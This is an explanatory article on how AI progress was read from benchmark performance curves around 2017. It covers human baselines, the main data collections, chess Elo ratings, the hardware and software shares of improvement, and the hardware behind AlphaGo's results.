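# Reading AI progress from benchmark curves: the performance trends of 2017

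## What a performance curve is, and who was drawing them in 2017

A performance curve in artificial intelligence (AI) is a graph that plots the best score any system has reached on one fixed test against time. Researchers had kept such records for decades for a few tests, including computer chess. In 2016 and 2017 several people began to gather records from many tests together, because AI was improving quickly and nobody could say how quickly. The main collections were a blog post by the mathematician Sarah Constantin, "Performance Trends in AI" (January 2017); Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), a public notebook from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation; and the first annual report of the AI Index, a project at Stanford University (November 2017). Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*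 (2013) was a forerunner of all three. Readers used the curves to judge what machines could already do, what they would do soon, and whether any of it pointed towards general AI, a system that can do most of what people do with their minds.

### Benchmarks, metrics and human baselines

The test behind a curve is a benchmark, a fixed task with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is the scoring rule, which turns a system's behaviour into a number. ImageNet, for example, is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by their contents. The system's task is to supply the right label, and one possible metric is the share of photographs it labels wrongly. The test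 photographs must differ from those the system learned from, because a system that had already seen the answers could score well from memory. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of test data. The state of the art is the best result reported on a benchmark up to a given date.

This way of working is older than modern AI. Raji and colleagues recount that computer buyers in the 1960s compared machines by timing them on standard jobs. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought the idea into speech recognition and machine translation as the Common Task Framework. Enrolled competitors used public training data, and a referee scored every entry in the same way. Researchers who had been used to new results twice a year could now check an idea every hour. The framework also produced the dated,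 comparable scores needed to draw a performance curve. Face recognition had no such scores before the 1990s, because few groups reported results on the same pictures.

Many curves carry a horizontal line for the human baseline, the score of particular people on the same benchmark. The line's meaning depends on who they were. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same test, instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, and then calculating what share of them the system outperforms. Baselines in use can rest on far fewer people. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) that "human level" on the Atari video games has meant the score of one professional games tester at the AI company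 DeepMind.

The AI Index now converts its main curves to a percentage of the human baseline, so a score 5% above the baseline appears as 105%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) uses this scale to show image recognition and doctoral-level science questions on one chart. The conversion makes the lines look comparable even when the people whose scores set the baselines are not.

### How a curve is put together

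The scores come from contests, leaderboards and papers. In a contest, an organiser sets the test and marks every entry. A leaderboard is a running table, usually on a website, that ranks results as researchers submit them. Papers cover the widest range of results but have the least supervision, since authors commonly mark their own systems. To draw the curve, an author puts the results in date order and keeps the running maximum, the highest score so far. If three systems score 70% in 2012, 68% in 2013 and 75% in 2014, the curve stays at 70% for two years and then steps up to 75%. The 2013 system doesn't appear on the curve. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) does show such results, drawing the records as a line and every other result as a dot. The method is still in use, for example in *The Rise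 and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which fits its trends to a running maximum of scores from developers' own reports and from outside testers.

Because this kind of curve plots a running maximum, it can show progress or a standstill but never a decline. It describes the best system of each year, which may perform much better than the typical one.

Results are also hard to date, because researchers often post a paper online and revise it later, sometimes with better scores. Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to the EFF notebook to date each result by the version of the paper in which it first appeared, but admitted that they had not checked this for roughly their first hundred entries. An error of a few months can change the slope a good deal on a benchmark that is only a year old, though it hardly matters on a chess curve that spans decades.

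Many benchmarks never get a usable curve. Ott and colleagues gathered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The benchmarks with long records are the ones many groups chose to work on, so their curves are a biased sample. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, especially when the measure guides the work, so progress on well-defined metrics will tend to overstate the progress people care about. For the same reason, she trusted contests, where the organisers choose the problems beforehand, more than surveys that pick examples after the improvement has happened.

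### How good, how fast, and why

People use the same curve to judge how good the systems are, how fast they are improving, and what is causing the improvement.

The height of the curve is some evidence of how good the systems are, but only on that test, and even there a raw percentage needs some interpretation. Ott and colleagues point out that guessing earns 50% on a test with two equally common answers, and that wrong labels in the test data may keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%. A larger difficulty is whether the test measures the ability it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers came to treat ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of vision or language understanding in general, although the tasks in such collections reflected what their makers could easily obtain.

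The slope of a performance curve shows how fast a field is progressing, but it depends on the units. Grace observed that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. In her example, progress in machine translation seemed to have slowed in percentage terms, but an extra percentage point of accuracy arguably adds much more to the usefulness of a translator that is about 90% accurate than to one that is about 30% accurate. Anyone who reports that a field is speeding up or slowing down has therefore chosen what counts as an equal step, often without saying so.

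The graph does not show what caused an improvement. Scores are outputs, and the inputs behind them include compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system), training data, better algorithms and researchers' working hours. Grace found inputs harder to measure than outputs, and mostly collected outputs. She estimated software's share of overall progress by subtracting a rough figure for the contribution of faster hardware. Eckersley and Nasser did not record the speed or efficiency of training, though they said they would have liked to. A flat stretch is just as hard to explain from the curve alone. Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for one: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling. The third is called saturation, the stage at which a test no longer separates one system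 from another.

### The collections

Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley, California. Her interest was in the distant future. If software minds one day improve as fast as their algorithms do, then the history of ordinary algorithms might show what that would be like: how fast, and whether in small steps or large jumps. She gathered what records she could find in six areas:

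- Boolean satisfiability, a class of logic puzzles
- chess and Go
- the factoring of large numbers
- physics simulations
- operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling
- machine learning

The largest number anyone had factored, for example, grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, and some optimisation programs roughly doubled in speed every year. Across the areas, better algorithms had contributed between 50% and about 100% as much as better hardware, and improvement looked fairly smooth on the scale of years. She described the report as a collection of first glances, and several of her series came from sources that had chosen them because they had improved quickly.

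In December 2016 Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, that development seemed to be speeding up but that nobody knew how large the problem was. He asked readers to email him ideas for assessing the field's progress.

Constantin's post appeared the following month. It took up a narrower question than Grace's: how much difference had deep learning made? Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and it had taken over much of AI research in the preceding five years. Constantin collected graphs and figures from rating lists, contests and research papers, and looked for a break in each trend at the point where deep learning arrived. The main claims were these:

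- In image recognition and speech recognition, deep learning brought a sudden jump above the earlier trend.
- In strategy games, and in the language tasks with a long enough history to graph, it did no better than the trend already under way.
- Machine translation and the Atari games allowed no clear verdict, because the translation metrics differed and the Atari games had no record from before deep learning.
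- In games, exponential growth in computing power and data produced exponential improvement in raw performance, so abilities far beyond the human level were more likely in game-like problems than elsewhere.
- Progress in image recognition was slowing down as systems approached or passed human accuracy.
- Nothing in the evidence suggested that the deep learning algorithms of the day were headed for general AI in the near future.

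Constantin soon withdrew the claim that image recognition was slowing and returned to the subject in *more on progress in image recognition* (2017). The post also offered an explicitly speculative explanation for the results, which was that deep learning might suit sensory material such as images and sound better than symbols and concepts. The evidence was uneven, since the chess series ran for many years but the conclusion about language rested on only three tasks (word analogies, question answering and paraphrase recognition).

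EFF launched its notebook in June 2017, and Davis (2017) reported on it that month in *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*. EFF said it was motivated by both curiosity and policy: there was no good single place to look up the state of the art, and it wanted to know which kinds of AI it needed to start dealing with on legal, political and safety grounds. Eckersley and Nasser arranged the data in three levels: problems, such as recognising what is in a picture; metrics for each problem, usually tied to a particular test dataset such as ImageNet; and measurements under each metric, which are the scores of particular systems on particular dates. A problem can also contain simpler subproblems or have no metric yet, so the notebook had room for abilities that nobody knew how to test. Eckersley and Nasser tagged some problems by whether most capable people can do them, only the very best people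 or organisations can, or nobody can, but conceded that comparison with humans was a very arbitrary standard. They declined to estimate when general AI would arrive.

The AI Index had a wider scope. It came out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science there, conceived the index and assembled its steering committee, which Clark joined. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* reported his complaint that people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI. In *Towards the AI Index* (2017), he wrote that the aim was to provide a factual basis for a public debate in which people were bound to disagree. The first report followed at least 18 measures, most of them unrelated to test scores. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates the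 volume of activity (conference attendance, investment in start-ups) from technical performance. It also lists a few areas where machines had approached or passed human scores and discusses why such comparisons are difficult. Growth in activity is not evidence of better performance, because a field can attract money and students while its systems fail to improve.

These collections shared data. Eckersley and Nasser merged in data from Grace, Constantin, and a list that Clark and Brundage had kept, and EFF supplied data to the AI Index. When two of the collections show the same trend, it may be because they contain the same numbers. Brundage's work was somewhat different because he also used the curves to make dated forecasts that he could later mark right or wrong.

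The EFF notebook is still online, under a notice that the project was active during 2017 and is no longer up to date. The AI Index has continued, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is its ninth edition, with separate chapters on the economy, medicine, education and public opinion. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, describes AI's abilities as advancing faster than anyone can measure them. According to the report's technical chapter, some tests meant to last for years are now saturated within months. The chapter also cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

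## Chess: fifty rating points a year, and whether that is fast

Chess has one of the longest performance curves in AI. Programs have played complete games since the 1950s, and a Swedish association of hobbyists rated them against one another from 1984 to 2023. The best program's rating rises almost linearly for about three decades on the charts that Constantin used in 2017. Readers accepted the numbers but disagreed about whether progress had been fast, because the answer depends on what a rating point is worth.

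### The Elo scale

Chess ratings use a system devised by Arpad Elo, an American physicist and chess player. A win earns one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The difference between two ratings then predicts what share of the points the stronger player will collect. For a player who leads by d rating points, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so the expected score is 1/1.75, or 57%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. A program that gains 50 points a year will be rated 500 points above its original version after ten years, which gives it an expected score of about 95% against that version, or odds near 18 to 1.

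The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A 50-point gain multiplies a player's odds by about 1.33, and a 120-point gain doubles them, whatever the player's starting rating.

Draws shrink the rating gaps between the best programs. Suppose one program wins 2 of 100 games against another and draws the rest. It scores 51%, which the formula converts to a lead of 7 points. Very strong programs draw most of their games with one another, so a real improvement at the top of a rating list may add only a few points.

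### How testers rate chess programs

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) described its methods in 1995. Members ran the games at home on their own computers, giving each side two hours for its first forty moves, and normally played matches of twenty games. They tested each program against old opponents as well as new ones, since its programmer might have tuned its prepared openings to beat current rivals. They calculated a program's rating from its score and the average rating of its opponents, and regarded matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless. By the end of 1994 they had played over 40,000 games.

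These ratings have wide margins of error. In SSDF's example, the program Genius 3.0 had 2,440 points on a 90 MHz PC, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 2,391 and 2,494. Two equally good programs could score 28–12 in one forty-game series and 12–28 in the next. SSDF told readers to ignore differences of 10 or 20 points.

A rating is also valid only within its pool, the set of players whose games went into the calculation. SSDF tied its list to human ratings by entering computers in serious tournaments, where they played several hundred games against people, but it still had to correct the list. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* lists cuts to all ratings of 49, 23 and about 20 points in 1985 and 1986, and another of 100 points in August 2000. Ratings can also change without such a correction. Deep Rybka 3 led the Swedish list with 3,238 points at the end of 2008 and 3,227 at the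 end of 2010, although neither the program nor the machine had changed. Grace noticed that the leader's rating in those years fell about as often as it rose. The falls made little sense as a record of the best available ability, because the older programs still existed.

A second group of volunteers, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), removes most of the effect of hardware from its ratings. Each tester times a standard program on their own computer and sets the time limit for games from the result, so that a slower machine gets more time. The CCRL tester Graham Banks gave an example in a forum exchange with nimh, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, of a fast PC that had 15 minutes for forty moves while an older one had 32. SSDF rated a program together with the machine it ran on and moved to faster machines over the years, so the Swedish curve combines better programs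 with better computers. CCRL's main list covered 1,394,344 games by 3,092 programs in May 2022, according to Banks in *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15*.

### Fifty points a year, and the jump of 2008

Grace estimated in 2013 that chess programs had improved by around 50 rating points a year over four decades. The cleanest evidence came from the Swedish list, where ratings rose fairly smoothly at that rate from 1985 to 2007. An older chart by L. Stephen Coles showed a rise of roughly 40 points a year from 1960. Grace judged the evidence consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress, but described the estimates as very noisy.

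The noise comes mainly from disagreement over how much a faster computer helps. SSDF estimated in 1995 that doubling the clock speed added about 70 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, that is 47 points a year, which leaves almost none of the improvement to software. David Levy and Monty Newborn credited hardware with 200 points for each additional level of moves a program could search. That implied roughly no software progress between 1978 and 1989, which Grace thought implausible. She calculated from a later change of test machines that doubling processor speed added only 0 to 30 points, or at most 20 points a year. Because these estimates differ so much, "about half" is only a reasonable middle value.

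The one obvious break in the line came in 2008, when the Swedish leader's rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238 within a year. Constantin attributed the jump to hardware. In fact two things had changed together: SSDF had begun testing on a faster computer with four processor cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had overtaken Rybka 2.3.1. SSDF also ran the new program on the old computer, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives the ratings:

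| Program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | old (1.2 GHz Athlon) | 2,925 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | old (1.2 GHz Athlon) | 3,066 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | new (2.4 GHz, four cores) | 3,227 |

The better program accounts for 141 points and the better computer for 161. The middle rating rests on only 190 games and has a margin of about 50 points either way, so the program's contribution could have been anything from about 90 to 190 points. Grace noted that two other rating lists jumped at around the same time without a change of hardware, so the contribution was certainly substantial. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also attributes the jump partly to hardware and partly to software, and puts the new rating four years ahead of the earlier trend. The jump was the largest in the chess record, and the new program contained no deep learning.

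### One line, two readings

Constantin's claim that exponential inputs had brought exponential improvement in games depends on measuring improvement by a program's odds against a fixed opponent. A program that gains 50 rating points every year multiplies those odds by 1.33 every year, so they double about every 2.4 years.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, drew the opposite conclusion from chess ratings in EFF's collection. Writing in January 2018 for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), he called Elo the natural measure of chess skill. He said progress by that measure had been remarkably linear for over 30 years, even though computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially.

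Felten was arguing against the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine more intelligent than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the designer's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that the rate was proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T over a time T, barely faster than a straight line. He accepted that nobody could be sure machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible from his knowledge of complexity theory, which studies how much more can be achieved with more computation. He argued that believers in an explosion had to show why machine design does not work this way.

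Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo points was really exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten agreed that the same progress would look exponential on a scale he called ExpElo, made by exponentiating every Elo rating. ExpElo would give the same predictions as Elo, using the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. Any straight-line growth can be made exponential this way, and a logarithm makes it straight again. Felten still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before people were arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides its players into 200-point classes.

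This is a weak defence of how he used the scale. The federation's classes are convenient for sorting human players, but they don't show that going from 3,000 to 3,200 takes the same increase in intelligence as going from 1,000 to 1,200. One commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that game results only put players in order, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, though he thought other tasks had a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition (where Constantin had already changed a conclusion by changing the scale).

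Chess was one of Grace's examples of her rule that progress which slows by one measure accelerates by another. As a program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating grows linearly. We can't tell from the ratings which of these should count as progress. To choose between them, Grace suggested that anyone who wants to know whether self-improvement would accelerate should probably measure the output in the same units as the input. Felten and Constantin both used different units, with computing power as the input and rating points (Felten) or odds (Constantin) as the output.

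Dates also avoid this problem, because the year in which a curve crosses a given level doesn't depend on how the vertical axis is scaled. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman play, so progress through the human range was slow in calendar time. The start and end dates are somewhat uncertain, because early ratings are rough and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won only one short match and may not have been the better player overall.

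### AlphaZero and the ceiling

Felten's critics also objected that his graph left out AlphaZero. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that this program, which had learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. That is 64% of the available points, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points under the formula. Felten put Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500, so AlphaZero was about two years ahead at the usual rate of progress.

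Felten argued that the gain would make little difference to the long-run trend because chess has a ceiling. If a player chooses a less than perfect move 1% of the time and each game lasts fifty moves, the player makes one error every two games on average, and so plays at least half of the games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, the player should get half the points from those games, or at least 25% of all the points. A score of 25% corresponds to a deficit of 191 rating points, so even a perfect player could not be more than about 200 points ahead. Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggested a ceiling near 3,600. Felten therefore expected the curve to flatten within a few years, on either scale.

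Other commenters questioned whether AlphaZero's rating was meaningful. One complained that DeepMind had switched off Stockfish's tables of openings and endgames and given it a fixed minute per move instead of letting it save time for difficult positions, and suggested a rating of about 2,780. Felten doubted that it was anywhere near that low but agreed that more experiments were needed. Another commenter thought it was wrong to treat AlphaZero as the next point on the line, because a system that could teach itself chess might learn other things too. The chart doesn't show that difference, since a hundred points gained through years of expert tuning look the same on it as a hundred gained in a few hours of self-play.

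The Swedish curve flattened after 2020. The list's top rating rose from 3,406 at the end of 2017 to 3,573 at the end of 2020, then gained only 13 points in the next three years. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers, and SSDF closed the list at the end of 2023. Felten's forecast was right for this list, but his explanation is harder to confirm, since frequent draws would also flatten the curve. The figure of 3,600 doesn't apply to other rating pools. On CCRL's list for fast games, Stockfish 14 already had 3,745 points in July 2021.

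One of Felten's readers, an international master in correspondence chess, proposed a more direct test. Complete tables of perfect play exist for every position with seven pieces or fewer, so testers could have programs play these positions without the tables and count their mistakes. This would show how far each program falls short of perfect play without relying on a rating pool, but only in endgames.

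### Old programs on new computers

The most direct way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run programs from different years on the same computer. This also lets a tester follow Grace's advice about units by measuring how much extra computing power an old program needs to match a new one. Hippke, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, tested old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware.

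The first experiment estimated how well a modern program would play on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) slowed Stockfish 8 by limiting the number of positions it could examine, and used ten thousand simulated matches against slower copies of itself and older programs to rate it at each speed. At about the speed of a 1994 home computer, a 486 running at 100 MHz, it reached 2,850 points, Kasparov's level in 1997. Deep Blue had needed 480 specially made chess chips to beat him. The comparison assumes that ratings from games between computers are equivalent to human ratings, and the test left the program with more memory than very old machines had. Still, Hippke estimated that old algorithms needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as new ones to play equally well, a gap too large for modest errors to eliminate.

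Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed testing old and new programs on both old and new hardware. In response, Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer had become about eight times faster over those years, and Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the computing power. Hardware's share of the progress was therefore 50% of the 379 points separating the versions on CCRL's list, but only 30% of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers had found by playing versions against each other. All these games were fast, at 30 seconds or less.

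Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to draw level. Eight times is three doublings and 32 times is five, so by this measure the programmers had contributed more than the chip makers. If their contribution came at a steady rate, it was equivalent to doubling the computer's speed every 19 months. Software progress therefore looks exponential when measured as equivalent computing power, but not when measured in rating points. This supports Constantin's description of the curve better than Felten's. It doesn't settle the question about self-improvement, because the better software came from programmers' work, which nobody measured.

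The comparison over a longer period was harder. Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 14 overnight on the same hardware, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which left the size of the gap unknown. A longer run of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 produced 18 draws and no wins for Rebel, which Hippke converted to a gap of 941 points, plus or minus 63. Rebel would then be rated 2,689 on a modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a Pentium from 1994. About 200 times the computing power had therefore added only 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between the two programs when each ran on a computer of its own time.

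That percentage depends on combining ratings from separate lists. Rebel's 2,415 comes from a 1996 Swedish list, before SSDF subtracted 100 points from every rating. If the modern list corresponds to the later, lower scale, hardware's share becomes 28%. Both figures are well below the share in the Stockfish comparison. Hippke's explanation is that an old program gains less from each successive doubling of computing power, so hardware's share shrinks as the period lengthens, from about half over 10 years to about 22% over 25.

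The estimate of hardware's contribution also depends on the program tested. Rebel gained 274 points from modern hardware, whereas Stockfish 8 lost about 550 when Hippke slowed it to the speed of a 1994 machine. The two comparisons used different pairs of machines, but much of the difference probably arises because programmers write for the computers they have, so a modern program makes better use of a fast one. Part of the progress therefore depends on hardware and software together, and no percentage split of that part would be fair. Grace's "about half" may be a sensible rough guide, but it is not a constant that applies to other periods or games.

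Researchers who build SAT solvers have routinely compared them on equal hardware. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false statements and finds values that make the whole formula true, or shows that none exist. At regular competitions, the organisers time every entry on the same kind of machine. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two successive competitions between 2007 and 2011, giving each problem equal weight. These times fell by an average of 35% over two years, although the organisers changed the machines slightly for 2011. The yearly reduction was 13% in the first interval and 36% in the second, so progress was uneven even with nearly fixed hardware. The AI Index later assembled a larger record, covering 69 solvers run on 1,076 problems. Seconds are a more natural unit than rating points, but someone still has to choose the problems and decide how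 much weight to give each one.

### Neural chess programs since 2017

Constantin had little evidence in January 2017 that neural networks would do well at chess. The main example was Giraffe, which Matthew Lai had built at Imperial College London in 2015. Its rating of 2,412 roughly matched that of a program from the late 1990s. Constantin considered learning from data more impressive than brute-force calculation. Constantin also thought it quite possible that such programs would improve with tuning, and eleven months later AlphaZero defeated Stockfish.

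The strongest chess programs have since come to use neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, led the Swedish list in the list's last two years. Stockfish added a small neural network for judging positions in version 12, released in 2020, but kept its conventional move search. The Swedish curve shows no break from these changes. The leader gained 44 points in the year that Stockfish's network arrived, slightly less than the long-run average, and only 3 in the year that Leela took first place. Constantin was too cautious about neural programs, but the observation that deep learning did not lift chess above its trend continued to hold on this chart.

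By September 2026 the leading programs were almost level. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives current standings for two chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. In Fischer random chess, Reckless has 4,101 points, Stockfish 18 has 4,093 and Leela has 4,080, all within one another's margins of error. In Chess324, Stockfish 18 leads with 3,829. The 264-point gap between Stockfish 18's two ratings does not reflect a difference in strength, because each list rates a different pool of programs playing a different game. CCRL's testers were about to start testing Stockfish 19.

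The neural programs have also made equal-hardware tests harder to design. Stockfish runs on a computer's ordinary processor, while Leela needs a graphics card to play at full strength. In the forum discussion *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (February 2026), one participant doubted that a match between them could be set up fairly, and the list's author agreed. Giving both programs the same time per move also doesn't account for the computing power used to train their networks.

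## Go: how much of AlphaGo's jump was hardware

Go programs were still weak long after chess programs had become strong. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo also ran on much more hardware than any earlier Go program, which accounted for some of its advantage. Chess testers can measure hardware's share of an improvement by running old and new programs on the same computer. Nobody did this with AlphaGo and its predecessors, and DeepMind never released the program, so any estimate has to rely on DeepMind's published ratings.

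### One stone a year

Go players measure a gap in strength in stones, meaning the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. Amateur ranks are about one stone apart. Learners work down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades from 1 dan.

Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The early record is poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ranks. One source is the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000, whose winner then played handicap games against strong teenagers. The handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but progress also stalled for three years. The evidence improved when programs began to play people on KGS, a public Go server that ranks both on one scale. Zen19, a version of the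 program Zen, gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. By 2015 Zen and its main rival, Crazy Stone, both held the rank of 6 dan, which is strong for an amateur.

The programs of this period, written mostly by individuals, pairs or university groups, chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program plays many partly random games to the end, spending more effort on moves that have led to wins. The number of trial games per move is a good measure of the computing power it uses. In the tests that Grace collected, each doubling added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher speeds, and she judged this consistent with hardware accounting for about half of all progress. Software mattered too, and in a 2008 test MoGo, then one of the best programs, played as well with 64 trial games per move as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024.

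### Four years or ten

In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, so the forecast was about a year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had told the magazine *Wired* that the milestone was perhaps a decade away. After AlphaGo's first victory, people at DeepMind and elsewhere cited opinions like his to show how sudden the win was.

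In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage reviewed these forecasts the day before the Lee match. He knew of no rigorous survey supporting the claim that experts had expected a longer wait, and the experts he knew of disagreed. At a conference in early 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose work had essentially solved one form of poker, and Bowling predicted superhuman Go within five years.

Yamashita's forecast came close to the right date, but it is weaker support for trend lines than it first appears. The best KGS rank rose more slowly in the years after his forecast, and Brundage thought a version revised in 2015 would probably have given a later date. The pace picked up again shortly before the news about AlphaGo, as small teams added neural networks to their programs. An experimental Zen briefly reached 7 dan, and Facebook's darkforest reached 5 dan after gaining two or three ranks in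 a few months. Yamashita also could not have predicted from his data that a large company would put a big team on the problem.

### Brundage's adjustment

Brundage argued that a fair comparison between AlphaGo and earlier programs had to account for hardware, data and effort. For hardware, he used DeepMind's ratings of the same program on machines of different sizes, with two seconds per move. The table gives some of these ratings, along with DeepMind's rating of Crazy Stone from a separate tournament at five seconds per move. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips that run neural networks quickly.

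| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

DeepMind's chart comparing AlphaGo with its rivals used the eight-GPU machine for the single-computer version. Brundage pointed out that the one-GPU version would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no higher than the latest Zen. The largest version used far more computing power than any earlier Go program on record. Brundage thought that comparing this version with Crazy Stone meant comparing two different states of the art, one for small teams with small computers and one for more than a dozen leading researchers with a huge cluster.

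Brundage did not quantify the other two adjustments, for data and team size. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 games by strong KGS players before it played against itself, and he had not yet checked what data its rivals had used. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two. He concluded that the result was impressive but somewhat less sudden than it looked.

The hardware adjustment is easier to judge in stones. DeepMind treated a gap of 230 points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning, as roughly one amateur rank on KGS, or one stone. On that scale, the largest AlphaGo was 5.4 stones ahead of Crazy Stone, which is more than five years of progress at Grace's rate. The smallest was 1.1 stones ahead, or about one year. At face value, hardware explains four of the five years.

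But this depends heavily on the one-GPU machine. A second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, while the next 278 GPUs, with extra CPUs, added only 430. This is probably because the program ran 40 search threads at once, all waiting for the same GPU. AlphaGo was already 3.5 stones ahead of Crazy Stone on a two-GPU machine, still a small computer by DeepMind's standards. Brundage's comparison therefore probably overstates hardware's share. The same figures are evidence against Constantin's claim that deep learning did no better than the existing trend in strategy games, a claim that fits chess much better than Go.

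Brundage would have liked to see Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,920 is a 60-fold increase, or about six doublings. At Grace's 100 points per doubling, a rough calculation suggests Crazy Stone would have gained at most 600 points and reached about 2,500, still below AlphaGo with two GPUs. This ignores AlphaGo's GPUs, but Crazy Stone had no neural network to run on them. Part of AlphaGo's gain came from hardware and software together, as with the chess programs written for faster machines. Darkforest would have been a better test, since it used neural networks and up to 64 GPUs, but it was offline after AlphaGo's victory and nobody compared the two on equal machines.

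Brundage also used the hardware study to forecast AlphaGo's rating in the Lee match, which would allow about five minutes per move instead of two seconds, or 150 times as much calculation. He extended the line relating GPUs to rating and arrived at about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvement in the program. His forecast is consistent with the table, where each doubling between 8 and 280 GPUs added about 54 points. At that rate, a 150-fold increase, or a little over seven doublings, would take the largest version from 3,168 to about 3,560.

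AlphaGo won the match by four games to one, and DeepMind later gave the winning version a rating of 3,739. That is about 240 points above the projection, a reasonable gap given that Brundage also expected the program to improve. The result doesn't confirm his assumption that extra hardware would keep raising the rating at the same rate, because DeepMind also changed the chips and improved the networks in the five months between the matches.

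### AlphaGo Zero

When DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, it listed the hardware that each version used in play. The version that beat Fan used 176 GPUs, and the one that beat Lee used 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Master, which beat the world number one Ke Jie, and AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs each. Even so, AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee version 100 games to nil after three days of training, and after 40 days it was stronger than Master. *Truth From Zero* (2017) gives its rating as 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The exact size of that lead is uncertain because a gap that large implies fewer than one loss in 5,000 games, and nobody has played a match long enough to test it.

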